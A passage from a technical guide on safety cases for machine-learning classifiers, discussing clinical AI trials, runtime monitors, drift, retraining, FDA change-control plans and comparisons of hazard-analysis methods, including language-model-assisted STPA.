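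Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests but 90.5% of those in the suppressed group, because the trial included only arrests that the classifier had flagged. If the dispatchers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the two percentages should have been close. The comparison is inexact because the researchers filtered the two sets of calls differently, but it suggests that dispatchers and the classifier tend to miss the same arrests. A later analysis of the classifier's errors supports this. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reports that the classifier often missed arrests when the caller described misleading symptoms, reported normal breathing or had trouble with the language. The dispatcher hears the same call, so a safety case should not multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both miss an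 arrest.

Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, suggest two reasons for the disappointing result. Dispatchers may have lost confidence in the software because of its false alarms, or they may already have been too good at recognising arrests to improve much. The second reason fits the recognition rates but not the timing. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. When the researchers suppressed the alert, dispatchers recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Showing the alert therefore saved only about two of the roughly 20 seconds that could have been saved.

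Dispatchers seem to have kept questioning the caller until they reached their own conclusion. That was not unreasonable, because 82% of the alerts shown to them were false. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. The trial did not test whether fewer false alarms or better explanations would have changed the dispatchers' behaviour. In hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues also think they should have trained the dispatchers more.

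If dispatchers in both groups had been required to act on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac-arrest response, or about 28 for each extra arrest. This would have raised the total number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the needs of other patients waiting for an ambulance.

In the group with alerts, dispatchers recognised 296 arrests but started resuscitation instructions in only 206 calls. A safety case that claims better survival also has to cover the step from recognition to instructions, which a better classifier may not improve.

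The trial barely tested for automation bias. The formula for missed patients includes both how often dispatchers dismiss a correct flag and how often they miss an arrest that the classifier did not flag, and the trial measured only the first. Dispatchers who get used to alerts may become less suspicious when none appears, but the trial excluded every call that the classifier did not flag. The same dispatchers also handled both groups of calls, so any habits they picked up from the alerts would have affected both groups. A better test of this risk would switch the software on and off for whole dispatch centres, for months at a time, and count every arrest.

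Lee, Kim and Chang found only one other randomised trial among 18 studies of AI in emergency dispatch. In that trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), Swedish nurses had to choose which low-priority patients should get an ambulance first when there weren't enough for everyone. They prioritised correctly 68.3% of the time with a risk score for each patient, and 62.5% without. The nurses had to rank the patients anyway, so the score may have suited their task better than an alert that interrupts a conversation. But the difference was barely significant, and Lee, Kim and Chang rated the trial at high risk of bias.

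### The Welsh ambulance safety case

The Welsh Ambulance Service considered adopting the Copenhagen software, and Sujan and colleagues published a plan for its safety case. The project, called ASSIST, is the one that Preston and colleagues singled out for studying the wider system of work. Its plan had three steps:

1. Analyse the hazards and outline an argument based on the risks and the resulting safety requirements.
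2. Turn the requirements for the whole service into requirements for the classifier and its user interface.
3. Test the system in a simulated call centre, measuring the time to recognition, the time to action, the users' experience and their workload.

The team also planned to interview 15 to 20 staff, from call handlers to risk managers. The plan is sound because it would test the interface as well as the model and could help explain the dispatchers' behaviour, which the Copenhagen trial did not explain. The Copenhagen evidence would not have carried over to Wales by itself, because much of Wales is rural, callers speak Welsh or Welsh English, and there are few recordings of cardiac-arrest calls in Welsh to train a model on.

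The project got stuck trying to get access to those recordings. Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023) report in *Information governance as a socio-technical process* that the team spent most of the project's two years learning the rules for sharing data and negotiating how to apply them. The team could not make the calls fully anonymous, because a voice can identify a person. It judged that asking callers for consent could cause distress, and it could not presume consent because safety testing did not seem to count as direct care of the patient. Regulators gave informal advice but no formal ruling.

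According to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* page, the interviews are complete and work on the safety case has started. The page lists no finished safety case and no results from the simulated call centre. Other teams should arrange access to local data before promising evidence that depends on it.

### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

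Swedish researchers have tested a classifier and its users together on a much larger scale. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, which in STPA terms is feedback. It also determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, which is a command. That command creates a separate loss scenario, in which the software gives a cancer a low risk score and only one radiologist reads the mammogram.

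| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit the researchers had set, and the whole confidence interval lies below that limit.

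Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose significantly, but this may overstate the benefit. The published rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings (interval cancers). Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening, and finding those raises sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer. For a safety case, the number of interval cancers is therefore the better measure of harm.

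This trial answers the question about missing flags that the Copenhagen trial left open. It followed women whether or not the software found anything suspicious, so a cancer that the software scored as low-risk and the radiologist then overlooked would count against the AI group. The trial does not separate the effect of the marks from the effect of choosing one or two readers.

AI advice can still mislead radiologists. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, they read 758 mammograms with and without it. With the advice, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, so their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. Some of those changes would occur in any second reading. Their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Overall, they missed 23 more cancers with the advice and raised 71 fewer false alarms. If missing a cancer is more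 than about three times as bad as a false alarm, the advice did harm on this set.

Half of the mammograms in that study showed cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, standard screening found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women in the Swedish trial's interim analysis. The developers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, so its advice probably moved the radiologists back towards being cautious about raising alarms, which suits a population with few cancers. The effect in a real screening programme could be much larger or smaller.

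A hospital can also change the control structure to reduce automation bias. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. The AI's result could not influence the first two readings, but the meeting could still wrongly dismiss a high score.

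### Matching the study to the claim

Developers often have plenty of evidence about the classifier alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a system on 115,973 screening cases and found that it would have detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader. This strongly supports a claim about the model, but it doesn't show how people will act on the model's output, and the Copenhagen classifier also outperformed the people it was meant to help.

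| Study design | Claim it can support | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone on recorded cases | The classifier flags enough of the real cases | People act correctly on the flags |
| Comparison of explanation methods | The interface can measure how far the explanations agree | Disagreement helps people catch errors |
| Simulated work with real users | Users notice and understand the output in the time they have | They will respond the same way after months of false alarms |
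| Same cases read with and without advice | The advice changes people's decisions | The change will be as large when the disease is rare |
| Randomised alerts on flagged cases only | Showing an alert changes what people do | The lack of an alert does not mislead them |
| Randomised trial of the whole procedure | People and classifier together stay within a stated limit on harm | The result will hold with other staff, software or rules |

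The claim in the safety case should cover only what the study tested. The Swedish trial supports a claim such as "In this screening programme, with this rule for assigning readers, interval cancers are at most 18% more common than with two radiologists." The safety case would still have to argue that a possible 18% increase is acceptable, perhaps because the most likely result is a decrease and radiologists have fewer mammograms to read.

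Changing what people are allowed to do with the output can invalidate the evidence even if the model stays the same. For example, if a hospital required doctors to act on the sepsis alarm for preterm infants, a trial in which doctors could overrule it would no longer support the claim.

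## Keeping the argument true after deployment

The stop-sign branch of the safety case assumes that no more than 1% of signs are half covered at any time of year. If the council stops trimming its trees, this assumption can become false without changing any test result in the safety case. A new sign design or a scratched lens can undermine other assumptions in the same way. Developers need a way to notice such changes and a response planned in advance.

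### Indicators, owners and responses

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, argues that companies should watch for danger by checking the assumptions behind the safety of their own system. Many instead use general measures such as maintenance backlog. One of her examples is the 1984 gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. An audit two years earlier had noted most of the practices that led directly to the accident, but the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them.

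Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* requires every indicator to have a stated assumption that it tests, a plan for how and when to check it, and a planned action in response. Someone must be responsible for checking the indicator and acting on the result. This may have to be someone outside the project, because project managers are under pressure to keep going. Agreeing on the response early makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome warning.

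The handbook describes how such checks were missing before two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The designers of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system assumed that pilots would follow its advice even if an air traffic controller told them otherwise. For a long time, the airline had not trained its pilots to do this, and apparently nobody was checking. The control centre was also assumed to have two controllers on duty at night, but it had got used to having one. Checking either assumption could have given a warning before the accident.

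For the stop-sign detector, a short list might look like this:

| Assumption | Indicator | Owner | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of signs are half covered | Survey of signs on the fleet's routes every season | Safety engineers | Avoid overgrown streets and recalculate the risk budget |
| The camera sees as clearly as it did in testing | Image rejections per 1,000 miles, and a daily test image at the depot | Fleet operator | Clean or recalibrate the camera before the next trip |
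| The training data include every sign design in use | Notices from road authorities | Development team | Keep off affected roads until the detector passes tests on the new design |
| The detector misses at most 2 signs in 10,000 | Six or more misses in 10,000 signs, found by comparing detections with the map | Safety manager outside the development team | Suspend driverless trips on affected routes and investigate |

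Some of these checks can wait until a particular event occurs, such as a notice about a new sign design. The handbook calls this kind of event a signpost.

Counting missed signs is a slow way to find out that the detector has got worse. A fleet of 100 vehicles that each drive 100 miles a day, at 50 signs per 1,000 miles, takes 20 days to pass 10,000 signs. A detector that is exactly on budget has only about a 2% chance of missing six or more of them, so the limit of six rarely causes a false alarm. But if the miss rate doubles, the chance of reaching the limit in 20 days is still only about 21%. The team should also track how far away the vehicle is when it first detects each sign, because if that distance starts shrinking, the detector is getting closer to missing signs altogether.

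A safety performance indicator is a metric with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses these indicators to update confidence in a claim while the system runs. Its example is a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones before release. In simulated driving, a program examines ten frames at a time and counts a frame as bad if the detector misses at least half of the cones in range.

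Adding three bad frames and seven good ones to the original results would lower belief in the claim only from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd and Heinemann's rule instead turns about a quarter of the belief into disbelief, then lets belief recover slowly if no more bad frames appear. A quick reaction is useful in an alarm, but the resulting number no longer estimates how often the detector works. The threshold also matters a lot, because a detector that missed one cone in three in every frame would never trigger the rule. The program could count missed cones only because the simulator knew where every cone was.

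### Runtime monitors

A fleet-wide indicator can take weeks to show a problem, while a runtime monitor reacts during the trip. It checks the classifier or its inputs and, if it detects a problem, triggers a fallback such as slowing down or stopping in a safe place. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) divide monitors into three types and build one of each for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

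- An operating-domain monitor compares current conditions with stated limits. Theirs checks the aircraft's position and angle.
- A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares each image with the training data. Theirs measures four properties, including brightness and colour saturation, and rejects an image if any of them is extreme.
- A model-error monitor looks for signs of a mistake in the model's internal values or output. It may use an uncertainty estimate, or notice that an object has vanished between frames.

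An input can pass one of these checks and fail another. Even in the training set, only 64% of the 12,212 images matched the intended operating domain, meaning they showed the runway from the specified approach path. Dario and colleagues removed the rest.

All three monitors could fail to catch a missed stop sign behind leaves on a clear day, because a missed sign has no score to check. The map is a better safeguard in this case.

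Monitors also reject good images. Suppose the monitor for unfamiliar inputs checks four properties and rejects the most extreme 1% of ordinary images on each. It could then reject up to 4% of ordinary images, or as many as one every 2.5 seconds for a camera that takes ten images a second. The vehicle can't stop for every rejection, so the designers have to decide how many rejections should trigger the fallback.

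The choice is a trade-off between missed warnings and needless fallbacks. In an invented example, the detector misses 10 signs in 10,000. A missed sign leads to a crash 1 time in 20, and a needless stop in traffic leads to a crash 1 time in 2,000.

| Per 10,000 signs | No monitor | Lenient monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed signs without a warning | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Needless fallbacks | 0 | 20 | 500 |
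| Expected crashes from missed signs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Expected crashes from needless fallbacks | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Total expected crashes | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Only the strict monitor keeps missed signs within the budget of 2 in 10,000, but it causes slightly more crashes overall than the lenient one. The best solution may be to change the fallback from stopping to slowing down. If this cut the risk of each needless fallback to 1 in 20,000, the strict monitor's total would fall to 0.075.

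Real monitors can do much worse. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested whether several monitors could catch a car detector's dangerous misses, meaning those that could cause a collision with a stopped car ahead. Their published rates imply that the test set contained only about 13 such misses. A neural-network monitor caught 11 of them but needlessly rejected 77% of all images. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught about ten.

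Salvi and colleagues' monitor needlessly rejected only 3% of images, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. They argue that it had little chance to help because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. That may be true, but the test provides no evidence that the monitor prevents collisions. The monitor's main benefit is producing readable rules about when the detector is unreliable, which engineers can use to restrict the operating domain.

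### The monitor as a controller

A monitor that can trigger a fallback gives a command, so analysts have to add it to the control structure and look for its unsafe control actions (UCAs). For the stop-sign vehicle, these include:

- Monitor does not command the fallback while dirt is hiding part of the camera's view [H1].
- Monitor commands a stop while the vehicle is in fast traffic with a lorry close behind [H2].
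- Monitor commands the fallback after the vehicle has passed the last point from which it can stop before the line [H1].
- Monitor ends the fallback while the camera's view is still blocked [H1].

Analysts should examine cases where a monitor intervenes needlessly as well as cases where it fails to intervene. SMIRK's monitor, for example, rejected real pedestrians. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) gives the similar example of an output check that suppresses correct answers.

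Human monitors need the same analysis. Hong and colleagues applied an adapted form of STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails, and initially added a dashboard to warn staff about problems. When they analysed the dashboard, they realised that nothing ensured that staff would check it regularly or keep responding after too many notifications. For the stop-sign fleet, alerting the operator is an incomplete response unless someone is on duty to read the alert and has the authority to stop the vehicles.

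People can also disable a monitor by changing its threshold. At Bhopal, plant staff turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool, then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed the early warning. The control structure should therefore include changing the threshold as a command by the development team or the operator, with its own UCAs.

### Adding causes to an uncertainty estimate

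An uncertainty estimate from the model alone leaves out how dangerous the situation is. A doubtful detection matters more at speed on a wet road than at walking pace in a dry car park. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine the two kinds of information for a car that parks itself. They work in four steps:

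1. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and use a fault tree to trace the events that could cause it. They also trace what could follow.
2. They link each event to measurable conditions in the operating domain, such as rain, light and speed, and give each condition ranges.
3. They turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. They add variables for the training data, the tests and the model's own uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, they run the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and see how much its answers vary.
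4. As the car drives, it enters the current conditions into the network, which returns an updated confidence value.

This makes the hazard analysis useful during operation, because the vehicle can respond to a known cause of failure before the detector's scores change. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used fault trees, but STPA's loss scenarios could supply causes in the same way.

There is still little evidence that the approach works. The researchers ran the network in a driving simulator and showed that it produced confidence values, but they did not report whether low confidence predicted errors or prevented collisions. Experts supplied the initial probabilities. The measure of data completeness is the share of images that show relevant scenarios, so 1,000 nearly identical images of one relevant scene would get a perfect score.

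Their program can also learn the limits of the operating domain from simulated drives, but some of the rules it learns look wrong. One allows driving above 57 km/h in heavy rain only when the fog value is at most 2,615. If that value is visibility in metres, as it is elsewhere in the paper, the rule allows fast driving in thicker fog but not in clearer air. Engineers should compare such rules with the loss scenarios before a vehicle uses them.

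### Drift and missing answers

Drift is a decline in a classifier's performance without any change to the model. The inputs may change, as when cities install brighter street lights, or the right answer for the same input may change, as when a new law gives a sign a different meaning. *Validation is not enough* describes a third cause in medicine, where staff change how they work and keep records, so the data no longer mean what they did when developers tested the model.

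Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect because this doesn't require knowing the right answers. SafeML, a method described in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, measures the statistical distance between recent inputs and reference data, then estimates how much performance may have fallen. Its users have to choose how much distance is too much. The first snow of winter could produce a large distance even if the detector still works well. The detector could also miss every sign with a new design, but if only one sign in 1,000 has that design, the distance would hardly change.

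A team needs the correct answers to measure performance directly, and these may arrive late or never. Comparing detections with the map reveals a missed sign only if the map includes it. A hospital may wait days for a laboratory result, and it may never test patients who raised no suspicion. If it tests only the patients that the classifier flags, it can count false alarms but not missed cases, so it also needs to test a random sample of unflagged patients. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes ACR Assess-AI, a monitoring service for medical-imaging AI used across several healthcare facilities. When the service detects a decline or a disagreement, people can review the cases and feed their findings back into the monitoring.

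Acting on a classifier's output can also change the data used to judge it. Suppose a sepsis alarm flags 100 infants, 40 of whom would develop a confirmed infection without treatment. Doctors give antibiotics early, which prevents a confirmed infection in 30 of those 40. The records then show only ten correct alarms, so the alarm's precision appears to have fallen from 40% to 10%, even though the model hasn't changed and the patients are better off. A model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk when an infant shows early signs of sepsis. To avoid this, the team needs to record treatments as well as outcomes, and should not count every infant who stayed well as a false alarm.

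The stop-sign fleet has a similar problem. If the operator keeps vehicles off streets where the detector struggles, the fleet's miss rate will fall, but this provides no evidence that the detector has improved. The logs will also contain fewer of the difficult signs that the team needs for retraining.

Performance can also fall when a classifier moves to a new place, which *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls an expected result of differences in patients, equipment and clinical practice. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that when researchers tested it at a large academic hospital, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18% of the patients with sepsis, so the model caught only about twice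 as many as chance would. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A single test like this can't show whether the model got worse or never suited that hospital. A hospital can find out by measuring the model's performance on its own patients in shadow mode, before doctors see any alerts, and repeating the measurement at regular intervals. The safety case should name the hospitals its evidence covers, and adding a hospital should count as a change that needs new evidence.

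### Going through a retraining

Suppose the team retrains the stop-sign detector to recognise the temporary signs that road workers hold. The model's structure and the rest of the vehicle stay the same, but the team still has to repeat the analysis.

1. **Losses and hazards.** These stay the same, because the vehicle still has to avoid entering a junction without stopping. A plan to drive on faster roads as well would require a new look at them.
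2. **Control structure.** The road worker now directs the vehicle, so the team adds them as a controller. It also checks that the object database can store a sign that moves.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The brake command has new contexts. For example, the decision component may release the brakes while the worker is still showing "stop", or keep them on after the worker has turned the sign round.
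4. **Loss scenarios.** The detector may see a worker carrying a sign to a van and brake for it. Retraining may also have changed the scores for ordinary signs, so a threshold of 0.5 may now produce a different mixture of errors.
5. **Requirements.** R1, which requires the detector to find at least 99% of half-covered signs in time, still applies. Hand-held signs need a requirement of their own and a share of the risk budget.
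6. **Evidence.** The survey of half-covered signs remains valid. So do the simulations of a detector that only just meets R1, because neither used the old model. The team has to audit the new labels and repeat all the tests of the model, including those on the vehicle's computer. A monitor that learned the old model's internal values also needs retraining and testing.

The team can reuse the recordings of 299 approaches to half-covered signs only if it kept those signs out of the new training data and did not use the results to choose between versions. Otherwise it needs to record approaches to new signs. If the team has linked its analysis and safety case in one computer model, software can list the items that depend on the detector, but people still have to decide what each change means.

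Testing only the new ability would not reveal errors that retraining introduces elsewhere. Suppose retraining also reduces the miss rate for half-covered signs from 2% to 1%. These are 1% of all signs, so the improvement prevents one miss in 10,000 signs. If the retrained detector misses one more of the other 9,900 signs, the total number of misses is unchanged. The team should therefore run both versions on the same recordings and investigate every sign that the old version found and the new one missed.

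Releasing the update is itself a control action, and Hong and colleagues treat upgrading a model without a thorough analysis as an unsafe one. In one of their loss scenarios, data scientists trust a new version's improvements and do not check how it works with the rest of the system. For the stop-sign vehicle, the team could also release the model too early, send it to vehicles with a different camera, or stop the rollout halfway and leave two versions on the road. A sensible plan would start with a few vehicles and specify which results would make the team restore the old version.

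### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer agree some future changes before it makes them. Manufacturers otherwise have to make a new submission each time they want to modify an authorised device significantly, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. To avoid this, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when it applies to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

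- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. The guidance applies to the FDA's three main routes for authorising devices: 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval.

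The FDA published final guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version on 18 August 2025. After the draft, the FDA widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the current version also covers labelling and quality systems, and includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change still needs a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable, so these are recommendations on how to write a plan.

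For example, the manufacturer of a classifier that finds blood clots in lung scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require a fresh test set from at least five hospitals, a sensitivity of at least 94% for each type of scanner, and no increase in false alarms. If the new version failed to meet any of these requirements, the manufacturer would have to keep the old one. The plan would not cover using the classifier on children or letting it decide which scans a radiologist reads.

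Setting limits in advance is a good idea for any classifier, because a team that has spent months on a new model will be tempted to accept a slightly worse result. The limits should come from the hazard analysis. Otherwise, an update could pass because its average accuracy is better, even though it misses more clots in one group of patients. A change plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If a hospital replaces its scanners or changes which patients it scans, the classifier can become less safe without any update, so the manufacturer still needs indicators for its assumptions about scanners and patients, and someone responsible for checking them.

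## Checking whether the analysis and the argument can be trusted

An independent reviewer is someone who had no part in writing the safety case. They may work for the same company, a customer or a regulator. They should start with the hazard analysis, because the rest of the safety case depends on it.

### STPA compared with FMEA and fault trees

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, at lower cost. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested part of this claim with 21 students in Stuttgart. They randomly divided the students into three teams of seven. Each team used STPA and two older methods, applying each method to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For each method, the students had two hours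 of training and then two hours to write software safety requirements.

| Average per task | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

Beginners took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA and 32% longer than with fault trees. They still produced about 10% more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA, and about 45% more than with fault trees. The STPA teams used almost all of their two hours, so they may have run out of time.

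STPA missed 30% of the types of requirement that the three methods found between them. The scoring may even have favoured STPA, because the types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which includes the missing feedback that analysts using STPA are told to look for.

The first row of the table doesn't show how many requirements STPA alone found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the figures in this row recall, which normally means the share of all the real items that a method finds. But the three shares add up to 100%, which would happen only if the researchers counted a requirement again each time another method found it, or if no two methods found the same one. The total also came from the students' own reports, so a team could raise its score by writing down trivial requirements.

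Only one team used each method on each system, so differences in the results could come from the teams rather than the methods. The comparison of DeepSTPA and ordinary STPA has the same problem. The experiment also doesn't show how much two STPA teams would differ on the same system, which a reviewer with a single analysis needs to know more than anything in the table.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise a case study in which Leveson and her colleagues used STPA to analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes. They found hazards that the standard civil-aviation process had omitted, particularly those involving software, people and operations. This fits the reasons for using STPA on a classifier. But Leveson invented STPA, and a reviewer would also want to know which hazards the standard process found that STPA missed.

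The effort STPA requires from professionals depends on how much they already know. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* estimates that someone who already works in system safety can learn the method within a few weeks. It recommends a pilot study with one or two people on a single threat, and notes that later analyses can often reuse parts of the first.

### Guide words and STPA in robot-assisted mammography

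Some patients cannot hold the position that a mammogram requires, and staff cannot hold them in place because of the radiation. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analysed MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that would support such patients.

The team combined STPA with SHARD, a guide-word method descended from HAZOP (hazard and operability study). In HAZOP, which dates from the 1960s, analysts apply words such as "more" or "reverse" to each part of a process and ask what could go wrong. SHARD has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. The team applied these to every step and decision in a diagram of the procedure. For example, applying "early" to positioning the arms gives "motion begins before all checks are complete".

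The team then applied STPA to the radiographer and the patient, and found that a radiographer might trigger the X-ray before checking that the patient's posture was stable, and that a patient might move before the robot had returned to a safe position. The two analyses led the team to revise all 19 of its original requirements and add eight.

| Source of the change | Requirements revised | Requirements added |
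|---|---|---|
| SHARD only | 10 | 3 |
| STPA only | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 2 |

SHARD contributed to 20 of the 27 requirements and STPA to 14. These counts don't show that SHARD is the better method, because the team ran it first and restricted STPA to human actions to avoid repeating technical faults. A full STPA would also have examined the robot's commands and probably found that the arms could move too early. The two checklists are very similar. SHARD's guide words "omission", "commission", "early" and "late" match STPA's types of unsafe control action (UCA), and "value" covers a command with the wrong content. However, SHARD has no guide word for a command that stops too soon or lasts too long.

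The requirements that only STPA produced are the best evidence that it added something. One requires the system to show when an automated decision, such as the detected posture, is still provisional. Another requires that it always be clear whether the robot or the radiographer decides when to move to the next step. Both concern what people believe about the machine, which is easy to overlook when going through a list of steps.

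Stefanakos and colleagues think that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. That is plausible, but they did not test it by having separate teams analyse the whole system. Some of the UCAs they list are really causes, such as a patient misinterpreting an instruction. They acknowledge that the analysis rests on a modelled procedure and expert opinion, because no hospital uses the robot yet.

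### Language models as analysts

Much of STPA is working through long lists, which language models do quickly. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to analyze the app that recommends hiking trails. With its help, they listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Finding hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

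The lists included hazards that the researchers say they would not have thought of, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. They also included "System lacks a centralized dashboard", which names a missing solution instead of a dangerous state. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards once there are seven to ten, far fewer than the fifty listed here. The model made it easy to list controls, suggesting 10 to 15 for each hazard, or at least 500 in total, but people still had to decide which mattered, and the researchers explored controls for only three hazards.

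Hong and colleagues did not compare their results with an expert's. They warn that developers may rely too heavily on the model, and that those without safety training may do a shallower analysis.

Newer tools try to control the model's mistakes. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe the typical ones: citing a safety standard that doesn't apply or doesn't exist, writing a constraint too vague to test, and leaving no record of which prompt and model produced a result. In their tool, a program creates four blanks for every command, one for each type of UCA. The model must fill each blank with a UCA or a reason why none applies. Automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording, and the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report until an engineer has fixed the errors or recorded a reason for overriding them.

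The blanks stop the model from skipping part of the table. But the model also writes the list of commands, and a command it omits gets no blanks. If it left "release the brakes" out of the stop-sign vehicle's control structure, the finished table would look complete, but H3, pulling away into the path of others, would have almost no UCAs.

Results also depend on the model. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design, then searched the analysis for words matching eight rules for running such a tool safely, such as logging every call to the model. The analysis matched all eight rules with a pair of stronger models and three with a weaker pair. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 UCAs per system, though some of the variation may come from differences between the systems.

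Even agreement between two analyses is hard to measure. The tool's first comparison method showed total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching items by meaning instead of by shared words raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. An early experiment also suggested that better instructions would make the tool cover everything on the researchers' list, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings.

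None of the four main findings addresses whether the tool finds the hazards that experts find. For now, a language model is best used as a second analyst. The human analysts should write their own list of hazards first, so that the model's suggestions don't limit what they think of. A named person should then accept or reject each of the model's additions, and a reviewer should ask to see the rejected additions as well as the accepted ones.

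### Looking for what the analysis lacks

Nobody can prove that a hazard analysis is complete. Even when analysts check all four types of UCA, they have to choose the commands and think of the contexts, and a proof would have to rule out everything that nobody has imagined. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes the "unknown known" as a particularly troublesome gap. This is an assumption so familiar that the people who rely on it don't notice it. For example, the engineers of a stop-sign detector might never write down the assumption that signs are fixed to posts.

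A reviewer can still look for gaps and estimate how many remain.

One way to check the analysis for omissions is to compare it with incident records. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps reveals another hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. For the stop-sign vehicle, the reviewer could collect ten incident reports that the analysts have not seen and check whether each cause appears in the list of loss scenarios. If two are missing, the best estimate is that the analysis omits 20% of such causes, but with only ten reports the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

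To estimate how many scenarios an analysis has missed, a second team can analyse part of the system without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the first team finds 40 scenarios for the brake command, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, or 80%. If it found the same share of all scenarios, there are about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 in total. The teams found 46 between them, so about four are still missing.

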